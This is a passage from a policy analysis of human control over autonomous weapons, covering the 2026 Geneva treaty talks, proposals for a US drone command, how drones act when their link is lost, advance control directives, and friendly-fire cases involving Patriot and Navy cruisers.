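American law does not require the Pentagon to choose the setting that is easier to recall, and currently no treaty does either. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

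The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026. Beforehand, *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026) described the talks as a discussion of what could form the basis of a future instrument. More than 100 states wanted new law, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year.

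Diplomats in Geneva could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban on autonomous weapons, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and still refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report after an all-night session that ran until nearly five on the morning of Saturday 21 November. The conference settled for a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The instrument has no agreed content or legal status, and states could still argue for years over whether to make it binding.

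The Guardian's report attributes the collapse to Russian objections, while Løvold and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also names the United States. Both explanations can be true, since Russia's refusal to accept one word decided the outcome on the last night, and American opposition had already made a strong mandate unlikely.

The new mandate contains no rule on intervention, so the talks would not currently require any state to fit an abort function. Earlier proposals suggest what a future instrument might contain. In 2023 the government experts who meet under the convention agreed that states should, when necessary, limit a weapon's types of target and the duration, area and scale of its operation. Harrow could satisfy those limits, because it searches for one kind of launcher in one area for 90 minutes. Since 2021 the International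 Committee of the Red Cross has asked for more, including effective human supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate a weapon in time. Harrow would meet that standard until the enemy jammed its link. A treaty on the Red Cross model would probably force designers to give up either the weapon or its ability to keep searching without contact. Under the consensus rule, Russia or the United States alone could block such a clause.

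## The Autonomous Warfare Command: central or local control of drones

Directive 3000.09 governs whether a drone like Harrow may enter service, but not which headquarters will command it. American officials and senators made several proposals for that in 2026. Some would leave drones with regional combat commanders, and others would create a separate central command for drones.

### How the plans developed

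General Francis Donovan, the Marine officer who leads U.S. Southern Command, acted first, ordering a drone command inside his own headquarters on 21 April. Southern Command directs American forces in Central and South America and the Caribbean. According to its *SOUTHCOM establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), the new command will use drones in operations as well as develop them. DefenseScoop's *Southcom creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to build up its drone prowess* (2026) lists maritime patrol, humanitarian aid and strikes among its likely missions. U.S. forces in the region were already attacking boats that they accused of smuggling drugs. Donovan's staff gave no date for the new command to be fully operational.

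On 29 April Hegseth told a House committee that the Pentagon would soon have a "sub-unified command" for autonomous warfare. This is a joint headquarters under an existing combatant command. A combatant commander can set one up with the Secretary's approval (DefenseScoop, 2026).

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in June. Section 917 of its draft defence act, U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would let the President establish a full combatant command called the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, or RASCOM. (Liang describes the new command as mandatory, but the bill says that the President "may" establish it.)

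Hegseth's next step, on 29 June, was to create a portfolio manager who oversees the buying of unmanned systems and reports to the Deputy Secretary. The job covers all ground vehicles, all small aircraft and almost all sea vehicles, according to a memo that Breaking Defense (2026) obtained. Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Pentagon’s New Drone Czar* raises the possibility that the Pentagon designed the office to make the Senate's command unnecessary.

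If so, the Pentagon soon changed its mind. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command of his own, under a four-star officer, as reported by Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare it. Its leaders are Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader who ran the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. Their memo of 30 November, which Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes, sets three main dates:

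- 31 December 2026 for talks with Congress about the command's powers;
- 7 January 2027 for sending President Trump a proposed commander;
- 1 October 2027 for initial operation.

### What the Secretary can do without Congress

Section 161 of title 10 already lets the President establish combatant commands through the Secretary of Defense, and section 917 relies on that power. The President could therefore probably create the headquarters by order, although the Senate would still have to confirm a four-star commander. Vincent's claim that a new combatant command needs authorisation by statute is probably too strong.

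Congress matters more for what the headquarters could do. Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities", meaning powers that normally belong to the Army, Navy and other services, such as buying equipment and managing careers. Myers (2026) reports in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that its start-up funds are to come from a budget bill that may not pass.

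Under the November memo, if Congress doesn't legislate, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Hegseth can give the new commander powers he already holds, including some authority over contracts, but he can't give a power that Congress has withheld or spend money it hasn't provided. The Senate's version also depends partly on delegation. Under section 917, the Secretary could let RASCOM's commander sign contracts of up to $20 million each for experimental and early equipment. Whether section 917 becomes law depends on the joint text that the Senate Armed Services Committee released on 8 December.

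### Supplying a drone unit and commanding it

A headquarters can supply forces, which means training and equipping units for someone else to use. It can also have operational control, which is the authority to give units their tasks and direct them in battle, including by calling off an attack.

RASCOM would mainly be a supplier, like the military services. Its commander would run joint training, write doctrine, set technical standards and test equipment. The commander could exercise operational control in another command's region only if the regional commander transferred it or the Secretary specifically directed it. Because the regional commands together cover the whole globe, RASCOM would have no region of its own. It would create and pay for a drone headquarters in each region, which the regional commander would direct. Under the draft, RASCOM would have no role in space systems, autonomous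 cyber capabilities, nuclear command and control, or missile defence sensors.

Hegseth's command is harder to classify as a supplier or an operator of drones. West and Strasiser describe its mission largely as building and sustaining cheap unmanned forces, which suggests a supply role. But Hegseth also promised to "fuse procurement with operations at scale". Under existing law, section 162 of title 10 puts forces operating in a region under that region's commander unless the Secretary directs otherwise.

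The table shows how each plan would affect a unit of armed drone boats in the Caribbean. Under every plan, the President and the Secretary could order the unit to stop.

| Plan | Who else could order the boats to stop | What the central office could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Southern Command's own drone command | Southern Command's commander, the head of the drone command and officers below | No central office is involved |
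| Senate's RASCOM | Southern Command's commander, the head of the regional drone headquarters and officers below | Find the boats unsuitable in tests or change the standards; give orders only after a transfer of control or a specific direction from the Secretary |
| Portfolio manager | Southern Command's commander and officers below | Redirect purchases and funding, and enforce technical standards |
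| Hegseth's Autonomous Warfare Command | By default, Southern Command's commander and officers below | Depends on the powers that Congress grants or the Secretary delegates |

Suppose that testers in the Pacific discover that a new software version for drone boats mistakes fishing skiffs for smugglers' boats. Under the Senate's plan, RASCOM's commander might be the first senior officer to know, but would have no authority to halt the drone boats in the Caribbean. That authority would belong to Southern Command's commander, who would not yet know about the fault. A phone call would solve the problem if the drone boats were on a six-hour patrol, but probably not if one of them had just begun an attack.

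The services already handle similar faults in aircraft by grounding the fleet, as they did worldwide with the Osprey after one crashed off Japan in November 2023. Section 917 gives RASCOM no explicit power to do the same with drones. The Secretary could assign it that power, and it would be worth doing so before the first serious software fault. The risk is that an overcautious headquarters would ground drones that a regional commander urgently needed.

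### The case for a central command

Supporters mainly want to fix a supply problem. The Pentagon's earlier Replicator programme tried to field thousands of cheap drones quickly. DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* cites committee staff as saying that the programme bought equipment without a coherent way to turn it into trained units for the combatant commanders. The staff want to centralise that work for now and return it to the services later. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* reports that they also drew on the unmanned forces that Ukraine created in 2024 and Russia in 2025.

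Senator Roger Wicker, the committee's chairman, describes a rescue in June in which Navy Task Force 59 sent an uncrewed speedboat to pick up two Army helicopter crewmen in the Strait of Hormuz. Wicker (2026), in *Wicker Helping Military Embrace 21st Century Warfare*, argues that such units should offer proper careers instead of temporary assignments. He says RASCOM would not be a standalone fighting force, and compares it to Special Operations Command, which Congress created in 1986. Wicker also has a local interest, since the boat's maker is expanding in his home state of Mississippi.

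Common training and standards could also make overrides more reliable. If every service used the same abort procedure, a sailor who moved to a new unit, or took over another crew's drones in an emergency, would not have to learn a new one under fire. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that the services are currently building separate software to connect their drones and sensors. Its account of Delta, Ukraine's successful battlefield software, is also a warning to central planners, because Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in Donbas and grew as front-line units asked for more.

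### The case against

The Air & Space Forces Association (AFA), in its *Letter on Robotic and Autonomous Command NDAA Provision* (2026), urged the Senate committee's leaders to drop the plan for a separate command. AFA wants the people who design crewed aircraft, submarines and tanks to develop the matching drones instead, so that the two work together from the start. The letter quotes David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, who argues that armed forces should organise around objectives and campaigns because a drone has military value only as part of a wider operation. Under a separate command, he writes, drones "risk being separated from the commanders responsible for the outcome of the fight". He expects "a new seam in command and control" that would complicate targeting, priorities and communications, and that enemies would exploit. Deptula is dean of AFA's research institute, so the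 letter and his commentary are not independent objections.

Section 917 would partly resolve this question by leaving operational control with the regional commander, so the officer responsible for the battle could still order the drones to stop. Special Operations Command similarly supplies and funds units that regional commanders direct.

But the regional drone headquarters would still get its orders from one four-star officer and its money, training and standards from another. If the two officers disagreed about how much freedom to give the software, the headquarters' staff would face conflicting demands. The comparison with special forces is also imperfect, because special forces are a fairly small group with distinctive missions, whereas drones may end up in every infantry company and on every ship. The more ordinary drones become, the less sense a separate command makes. The committee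 staff seem to accept this, since they expect to hand the work back to the services, although four-star headquarters are hard to close.

Critics told Responsible Statecraft that RASCOM would create redundancy and waste. The Pentagon had recently considered cutting its combatant commands from 11 to 8.

The Senate's division of labour seems sensible for supply and reasonably safe for command, as long as the Secretary rarely uses the exception. A crisis would be the worst time for the Secretary to move operational control to the central command, because the move would create the seam that Deptula fears.

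### Drones that fly with fighters

Deptula's objection is strongest when a drone and a crewed aircraft fight together. The US Air Force is developing collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly with crewed fighters, and in 2024 it planned a force of more than 1,000. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?*, from the same year, concludes that the mission should determine whether these jets take orders from the pilot they accompany or from an operations centre, where staff can see the whole campaign.

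| Mission | Who should direct the drones | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting enemy fighters or attacking air defences | The flight leader in the cockpit | The situation changes too fast for distant staff |
| Defending a wide area against aircraft and missiles | An air defence commander in an operations centre or radar aircraft | The drones must work with ships and ground batteries |
| Planned strikes on supply lines | The operations centre | Many weapons must arrive in the right order |
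| Searching an area for moving targets | The flight leader | Nobody knows in advance where the targets are |
| Supporting troops in contact | A controller on the ground | The controller can follow the ground battle |

In one of CSIS's examples, F-35 fighters and their drones are hunting enemy aircraft when the operations centre learns that an enemy squadron is about to attack a high-value aircraft hundreds of miles away. The centre redirects the drones to protect it. The F-35 pilots carry on without the drones, at greater risk than they had planned for.

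The centre has the higher authority and may well be right to recall two drones, but its staff may not know that the flight leader has just ordered those drones to hold off a fighter behind her. The drones need a rule for which order to obey. One option is to let only one person at a time give them new tasks, while allowing both the pilot and the centre to abort an attack. This would usually be safe, because mistakenly stopping an attack tends to do less harm than mistakenly continuing one, but it would be dangerous when the pilot's survival depends on the attack.

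CSIS assumes that both sides can still support their forces from space and through cyber operations after a month of war. This assumption favours control from the operations centre, which depends on long-distance communications. A pilot a few kilometres from a drone has a link that is usually harder to jam. If the satellites failed, that pilot might be the only person who could override the drone.

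### When the link fails

If the pilot's link fails too, the drone follows a setting that someone chose before take-off. Directive 3000.09 leaves this setting largely to designers and mission planners, who have four basic choices.

| Setting | Advantage | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Return to base | Ends the mission and saves the drone | An enemy can send it home with a jammer or follow it to the launch site; friendly air defences may mistake it for an attacker |
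| Loiter | Gives a brief fault time to clear | The drone uses up fuel and is an easy target, and still needs an instruction for when the wait ends |
| Continue | Jamming alone doesn't defeat the mission | The drone may carry out an attack that its commander has cancelled |
| Self-destruct | Prevents capture and any later attack | A short radio fault destroys a working drone, and debris may hit people below |

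A drone that loses its link can return to base only if its navigation and software still work. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. A software fault kept it from following its programmed route home, and it entered the restricted airspace around Washington before operators regained control. A year earlier, operators had lost control of an armed Reaper drone over Afghanistan, and the Air Force sent a fighter to shoot it down before it left Afghan airspace. Shooting down a drone is a crude override that works without a link, but only if an armed aircraft can reach the drone in time.

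Planners can combine the settings. A surveillance drone that loses its signal might circle for five minutes, climb to look for the signal and then fly home. An armed drone might continue if an operator had already confirmed its target but return if it was still searching. This would be a sensible default for many missions because the drone could carry out an attack a person had chosen but couldn't start a new one alone. It could still attack after the order had been cancelled or a bus had pulled up next to the target.

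A central command would probably write the default settings, because section 917 makes RASCOM responsible for standards and tactics. A default that suits a training range in Nevada could be a bad choice near a front line, where returning drones reveal the launch site. But if every company chose its own settings, neighbouring units and air defence crews could not predict where a stray drone would go. A reasonable compromise is for the central command to forbid the most dangerous combinations and for the local commander to choose among the rest and tell the neighbours what to expect.

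### What jamming has changed in Ukraine

Drones in Ukraine routinely lose their link to the operator. CSIS reports that drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, and that most still depend on a continuous connection to an operator. When jamming, terrain or distance breaks the connection, most of them crash or drift off course. A single strike by a small attack drone can require three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack.

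Both armies therefore have reason to give the drone some of the operator's work. CSIS describes software that recognises targets and helps with navigation as already routine in Ukraine. Typically, the operator picks a vehicle on the screen and the drone follows it for the last stretch, where the radio signal is often weakest. A person has still chosen the target, but once the signal is lost, nobody can abort the strike, and the operator may not see a child run up to the vehicle three seconds before impact.

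Russia's V2U can reportedly choose targets itself. CSIS calls it the closest thing to a fully autonomous drone in the war but says no army has yet fielded a drone that can do everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike.

Fibre-optic drones are good evidence that, on short flights against a chosen target, an army can resist jamming without handing decisions to the machine or giving up its override. Both sides fly these drones, which unwind a thin cable behind them. Radio jamming can't break that connection, so the operator keeps the video feed and the controls until impact. The cable limits range and can snag or snap, so it is poorly suited to a drone that must search a large area or fly in a swarm.

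### Directives that commanders sign in advance

Where an army can't keep a link to its drones, it can at least make decisions more carefully beforehand. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes that commanders prepare an "advance control directive" before they deploy an autonomous system. It would work like a contract, setting out what the system will and won't do when events move too fast for a person to follow, or so slowly that the person's attention wanders. Devitt takes the idea from medicine, where patients write advance care directives to say which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves.

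The commander would first spend time with the system in simulations, exercises and trials. Simulators would slow down a fast weapon so that the commander could examine each decision, and speed up a submarine drone that does almost nothing for weeks. Experts would explain the likely outcomes. To be ready to write the directive, the commander would need to understand what the machine can do and under what conditions it halts, and to reason well about probabilities and hypothetical situations.

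What a commander is told before signing matters as much as the signature. In medicine, misleading or incomplete information can undermine a patient's directive. Devitt argues by analogy that a commander who received only selected facts about a weapon could not bear full moral responsibility for it. A programme office that hid poor test results would struggle to put all the blame on the officer who signed.

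Devitt acknowledges that advance care directives have helped some patients, including some with dementia, but that much evidence shows they often fail to improve the outcomes that matter. Patients can't foresee every combination of illness and treatment, and their condition changes quickly near the end of life. War is at least as hard to predict. Devitt replies that a machine, unlike a patient, can have a limited set of functions and won't change its mind about the agreement.

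That reply works better for a simple weapon than for a complex one. A directive for a gun that fires only at incoming rockets could cover most situations the gun will face, but one for a drone that searches a city could run to hundreds of pages and still leave out the one the drone encounters. When a hospital patient's directive doesn't fit the situation, a relative or doctor can interpret it, but nobody can do that for a drone without a communications link.

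Devitt also wants directives to cover failures to act. In one example, an autonomous vessel comes across a stranded ship carrying Australian citizens. Helping them might reveal the vessel's position, but ignoring them might leave them to die. An officer at sea would have to choose on the spot, but an autonomous vessel needs an instruction from someone who anticipated the problem.

A useful directive for a drone would also have to specify who may revoke it, who takes it over if the commander dies, and when it expires. The expiry time is probably the most valuable, because it works without a communications link. A commander might authorise attacks for 20 minutes at a time and renew the permission by radio. This involves the same trade-off between recall and jamming as a self-destruct timer on Harrow.

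## Air and missile defence: seconds to stop a wrong shot

Air defence crews have worked under preset rules and short-lived permissions for decades, because a missile can arrive before an officer finishes a phone call. Their best-documented mistakes involve the Patriot, a system of radars, launchers and control stations. The US Army fielded it in 1984 to shoot down aircraft and later adapted it to stop ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriots shot down two friendly jets, killing the three people aboard.

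### Patriot's two modes

A Patriot battery keeps a human in the loop in semi-automatic mode. In automatic mode, the human is on the loop, and the battery fires unless an operator halts it. The operator can abort the missile in flight in both modes.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that was briefly in service in the 1970s. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, heard this from one of the contractor's engineers. Safeguard's computers were meant to fight at the edge of space at the start of a nuclear war, when a mistaken shot would hardly have mattered. Patriot works much lower, in airspace that friendly and civilian aircraft also use.

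The Army first told crews not to use automatic mode. It dropped that rule in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud missiles came in too fast for people to handle each step of an attack. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 on the dangers of automating air defence, but the Army kept using automatic mode, shortened the training and staffed the batteries with less experienced crews.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew's display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for them. The crew fired after their equipment sent an electronic query used to identify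 friendly aircraft and received no reply.

The British summary describes the launch as the crew's decision, but the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the Patriots' operating protocol in Iraq was "largely automatic". The exact operating mode may not have mattered much, because the crew had about a minute to decide and the Army had trained them to fire early and trust the system.

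Several other people could have prevented the shot, most of them well before that minute began.

| Who | What would have helped | What got in the way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Those who set the software's criteria | A narrow definition that fitted the missiles Iraq was known to have | They used a broad one that covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide |
| Airspace planners | A return route that avoided the batteries | They did not allow for where the batteries were |
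| The Tornado's crew | The procedure for flying with a failed identification system | Their system had a fault, and the cockpit probably gave no warning |
| Battalion headquarters | A wider picture of the aircraft nearby | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbour |
| The Patriot crew | Waiting, since the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed | They believed a missile was about to hit them |

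U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that CENTCOM blamed the mistake on the failed identification system and found no negligence. The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the rules of engagement. The board's account is more useful because aircraft electronics fail fairly often, and safe rules have to allow for that.

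### The F/A-18

Commanders reacted to the loss of the Tornado by putting the launchers on standby while leaving the batteries in automatic mode, so nothing could fire until somebody brought a launcher back to ready. According to Hawley, they apparently wanted a second look before each shot.

On 2 April, radar showed what appeared to be a ballistic missile near Karbala, in central Iraq. The battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were still in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Electromagnetic interference had created a false radar track. The interceptor searched for a target with its own seeker and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

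The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports CENTCOM's different version, in which two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, each report made the others more confident, and the centre ordered two launches. The two versions agree on the launch if CENTCOM's investigators treated the order to ready the launchers as an order to fire. They still disagree about whether the radars had misread a real jet or shown a missile that didn't exist. Hawley wrote years later, but he led the Army's study of how the crews had performed, and he explains the false track, which CENTCOM's summary doesn't. On either account, agreement among three sets of operators was weak evidence, because the same fault could have misled them all.

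An Army board recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. CENTCOM announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. The director had the right and the means to abort, but had only seconds to realise that an order to get ready had started an attack.

### Why the error rate looked acceptable

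Patriot performed well in its main role, defending against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas over 30 days, and the batteries engaged all nine, with eight clear successes and one probable one. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period.

When flights far outnumber enemy missiles, even a very small error rate does a lot of damage. Patriot's two mistaken attacks in 41,000 flights amount to about one in 20,000, which would be an excellent test result. But Patriot had only nine real missiles to engage, so two of its 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft. A crew that saw the missile symbol in Iraq therefore had much more reason to doubt it than a crew facing a heavy raid.

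Crews had trained for the heavy raid. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air. The electronic identification system had also performed badly in many exercises before the war, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

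### What changed afterwards

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which controlled the Patriots' engagements, barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval for each shot. This stopped the mistakes, but Hawley points out that units often have too little time to ask when a ballistic missile is incoming, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened not to fire any more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

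The Army later added oversight to its firing decisions, added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught operators to question the software's classification. The RAF decided to check each aircraft's identification system by radio after take-off and to fit a cockpit warning that covered every kind of failure. The Defense Science Board wanted new software and displays to give operators more control.

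Hawley doubts that this was enough. Crews still moved to other jobs before they became expert, and tests of new software still produced the same kinds of error when events did not follow the script. In his experience, a supervised weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. An Army general described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

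### Misreading correct data: USS Vincennes and USS Gettysburg

More human control doesn't reliably prevent a wrong shot either. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members, who were also fighting Iranian gunboats, told Captain Will Rogers that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship. Rogers had authority to fire on an aircraft he judged to be a threat, and he fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

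CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) blames cognitive overload for the Vincennes's attack and suggests that better automation might have prevented it by combining the data for the crew. That seems plausible. The crew needed to believe their computers, whereas doubt would have helped the Patriot crews. Calling a higher headquarters would have helped little if the ship had passed on the same wrong description.

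In December 2024, during the fighting with the Houthis in Yemen, a similar ship, the cruiser USS Gettysburg, made a similar mistake. It fired at two F/A-18s from its own carrier group within about a minute and targeted a third, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The first missile hit its jet just after both aviators had ejected. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the second missile deactivated before impact, and that the jets had appeared on the crew's screens as unknown contacts despite "multiple data points" that should have identified them as friendly.

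The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* quotes the Navy's investigation, which called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". The investigation also found that action at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy's summary, quoted by Janes, lists a "lack of forceful backup" among the causes, meaning nobody on the cruiser challenged the captain hard enough. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* adds that people on board ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. If so, somebody noticed the mistake in time to speak, but the call to stop was not carried out at the console.

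### The 2026 Gulf fighting

The war between the United States and Iran has produced at least two more cases. On the morning of 2 March 2026, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, which suggested that another ground battery had misread its radar.

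Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* later reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter was probably responsible. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that a single pilot may have fired three missiles while responding to drones. If these reports are right, a person misidentified the aircraft, and the incident has little bearing on automatic modes. An American commander who saw the mistake would also have had no direct authority over the pilot and would have needed a Kuwaiti officer to call off the attack.

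Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that the Congressional Research Service counts the three jets as losses to friendly fire. But neither government appears to have published an inquiry into how the jets were lost.

On 4 December an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. According to CENTCOM's preliminary assessment, quoted in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026), the pilot ejected because another US aircraft had targeted the jet incorrectly. The full investigation continues. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has replaced the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting".

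### Hold, tight and free

A higher command that can't approve each shot can still change what its batteries may shoot at. American and other NATO forces do this with three weapons-control orders, which determine whether a battery may fire at an unidentified aircraft.

| Order | What a battery may fire at | When it makes sense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons hold | Only targets that are attacking it, or that a superior orders it to engage | Many friendly or civilian aircraft are about |
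| Weapons tight | Only targets that it has positively identified as hostile | Friendly and enemy aircraft are both likely |
| Weapons free | Anything that it has not positively identified as friendly | Almost no friendly aircraft are about |

A commander can set a different order for each area, height or type of target, and change it by radio, so the authority delegated to a battery can widen and narrow during the day. For example, a battery might be at weapons free against ballistic missiles and weapons hold against aircraft, then move to weapons tight against aircraft for an hour while enemy bombers are in the air.

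Two emergency orders apply to single targets. In American usage, "cease fire" stops new shots at a target but lets missiles already in the air continue, while "hold fire" also requires the crew to destroy those missiles if they can. The names are easy to confuse with each other and with "weapons hold".

These controls would not have saved the Tornado. The Patriots in Iraq had no assigned role against aircraft, a stricter limit than weapons tight. But the software had labelled the jet as a missile attacking the battery, and crews may fire in self-defence even under weapons hold. Restrictions on attacking aircraft therefore do not protect an aircraft that the battery has mistaken for a missile.

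### How long is left for a phone call

In an illustrative case, a missile flies straight at a battery at 1,000 metres a second, and the radar first tracks it at 100 kilometres, 100 seconds before impact. The battery has 80 seconds to hit it, because the interception must happen at least 20 kilometres out for the wreckage to fall short. An interceptor that averages 1,000 metres a second needs 20 of those seconds to reach that point. If the software takes 10 seconds to classify the track and the operator takes 20 to read the display and decide, 30 seconds remain for a call to higher headquarters.

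The second column below repeats the calculation for a long-range missile that the defender must hit while its engines are burning, which in this case is the first three minutes after launch.

| | Missile approaching a battery | Missile climbing from its launch site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time until the last possible hit | 80 s | 180 s |
| Detection after launch | none (the clock starts at first track) | 30 s |
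| Classification | 10 s | 20 s |
| Operator reads and decides | 20 s | 20 s |
| Interceptor's flight | 20 s | 100 s |
| Left for a call | 30 s | 10 s |

The defender has more than twice as long against the climbing missile but less time for the call, because the interceptor has much further to go. If the missile's engines burned for only 150 seconds, the operator would be 20 seconds too late even without calling anyone.

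Thirty seconds might be enough for a well-drilled question and answer on an open line, but the crew has that long only with a clear view out to 100 kilometres. If hills hid the missile until it was 60 kilometres away, the crew would be 10 seconds short before it could even ask the question. A crew that wants time for a second shot in case the first one misses would also have no time to ask, because the first interceptor would have to leave 20 seconds after first track, 10 seconds before the operator finishes reading the display.

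In automatic mode, the operator calls headquarters after the launch. The battery fires at 10 seconds, and its interceptor meets the missile 45 seconds later. If the operator needs 20 seconds to spot a mistake and 5 to send the abort command, that leaves 20 seconds to ask a superior. If headquarters doesn't answer, the attack goes ahead, whereas in semi-automatic mode the battery would not fire.

### Who would authorise a shot by Golden Dome

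Golden Dome, the missile shield for the United States that President Trump ordered in January 2025, would face a problem like the one in the second column. It would have sensors and some of its interceptors in orbit. General Michael Guetlein, who manages the programme, said on 14 September 2026 that its command system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and that the military can automate more of its decisions as the threat accelerates.

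Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, accept that nobody could approve each shot against hundreds of launches. They object that Guetlein described a slider without explaining who moves it. Somebody must decide that the threat has accelerated, which attacks the system may then make alone, and what it does with a track that could be a launch or debris. An enemy might also learn what moves the slider. Gopalaswamy and Dant support the programme and write partly from industry's point of view. They also report that no contract so far covers the rule connecting a sensor to an interceptor, although 12 companies have agreements to build prototype interceptors by 2028.

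No official appears to have publicly named the office that would authorise a shot. Northern Command already directs the interceptors in Alaska and California that defend the United States against long-range missiles, so its commander is a plausible candidate. The President or the Secretary of Defense could set the conditions for automation in advance and leave that commander to apply them, which would be predelegation in the usual sense.

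Guetlein's scheme probably works best in a crisis that builds over days, when the leadership has time to debate the setting. In a surprise attack, the system would still be on its peacetime setting when the first missiles came, and a person would have to approve each shot with perhaps ten seconds to spare. Leaving the automation on all the time would solve that, but the system might then fire at a foreign rocket carrying a satellite.

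Gopalaswamy and Dant recommend the example of Israel's Home Front Command, where a radar detection can set off sirens with no person involved because officials wrote the rules beforehand and tested them against thousands of real launches. The method is useful, but a false interception might start a war, whereas a false siren sends people to a shelter for a few minutes. Golden Dome also will not have thousands of real attacks to test its rules against.

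### Whether switching the weapon on is the decision

When operators have only seconds to stop a wrong shot, the important decision may come earlier. CNAS, like Miller and Wood, places it at the point when people set a weapon's limits and switch it on. American forces have long accepted this, and Directive 3000.09 exempts many defensive weapons of this kind from senior review.

The argument is strong when the surroundings are simple. CNAS gives the example of CAPTOR, a deep-water mine from 1979 that listened for submarines, ignored surface ships and released a torpedo by itself. There are no civilians at that depth, and friendly submarine crews knew where the mines were, so an officer who laid one could foresee nearly everything it might encounter. The Pentagon was more cautious with LOCAAS, a small flying weapon that could travel up to 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for missile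 launchers, or a larger area if the targets were closer. It worked in tests, but the department never fielded it because the risk of a wrong attack grew with the area and length of the search.

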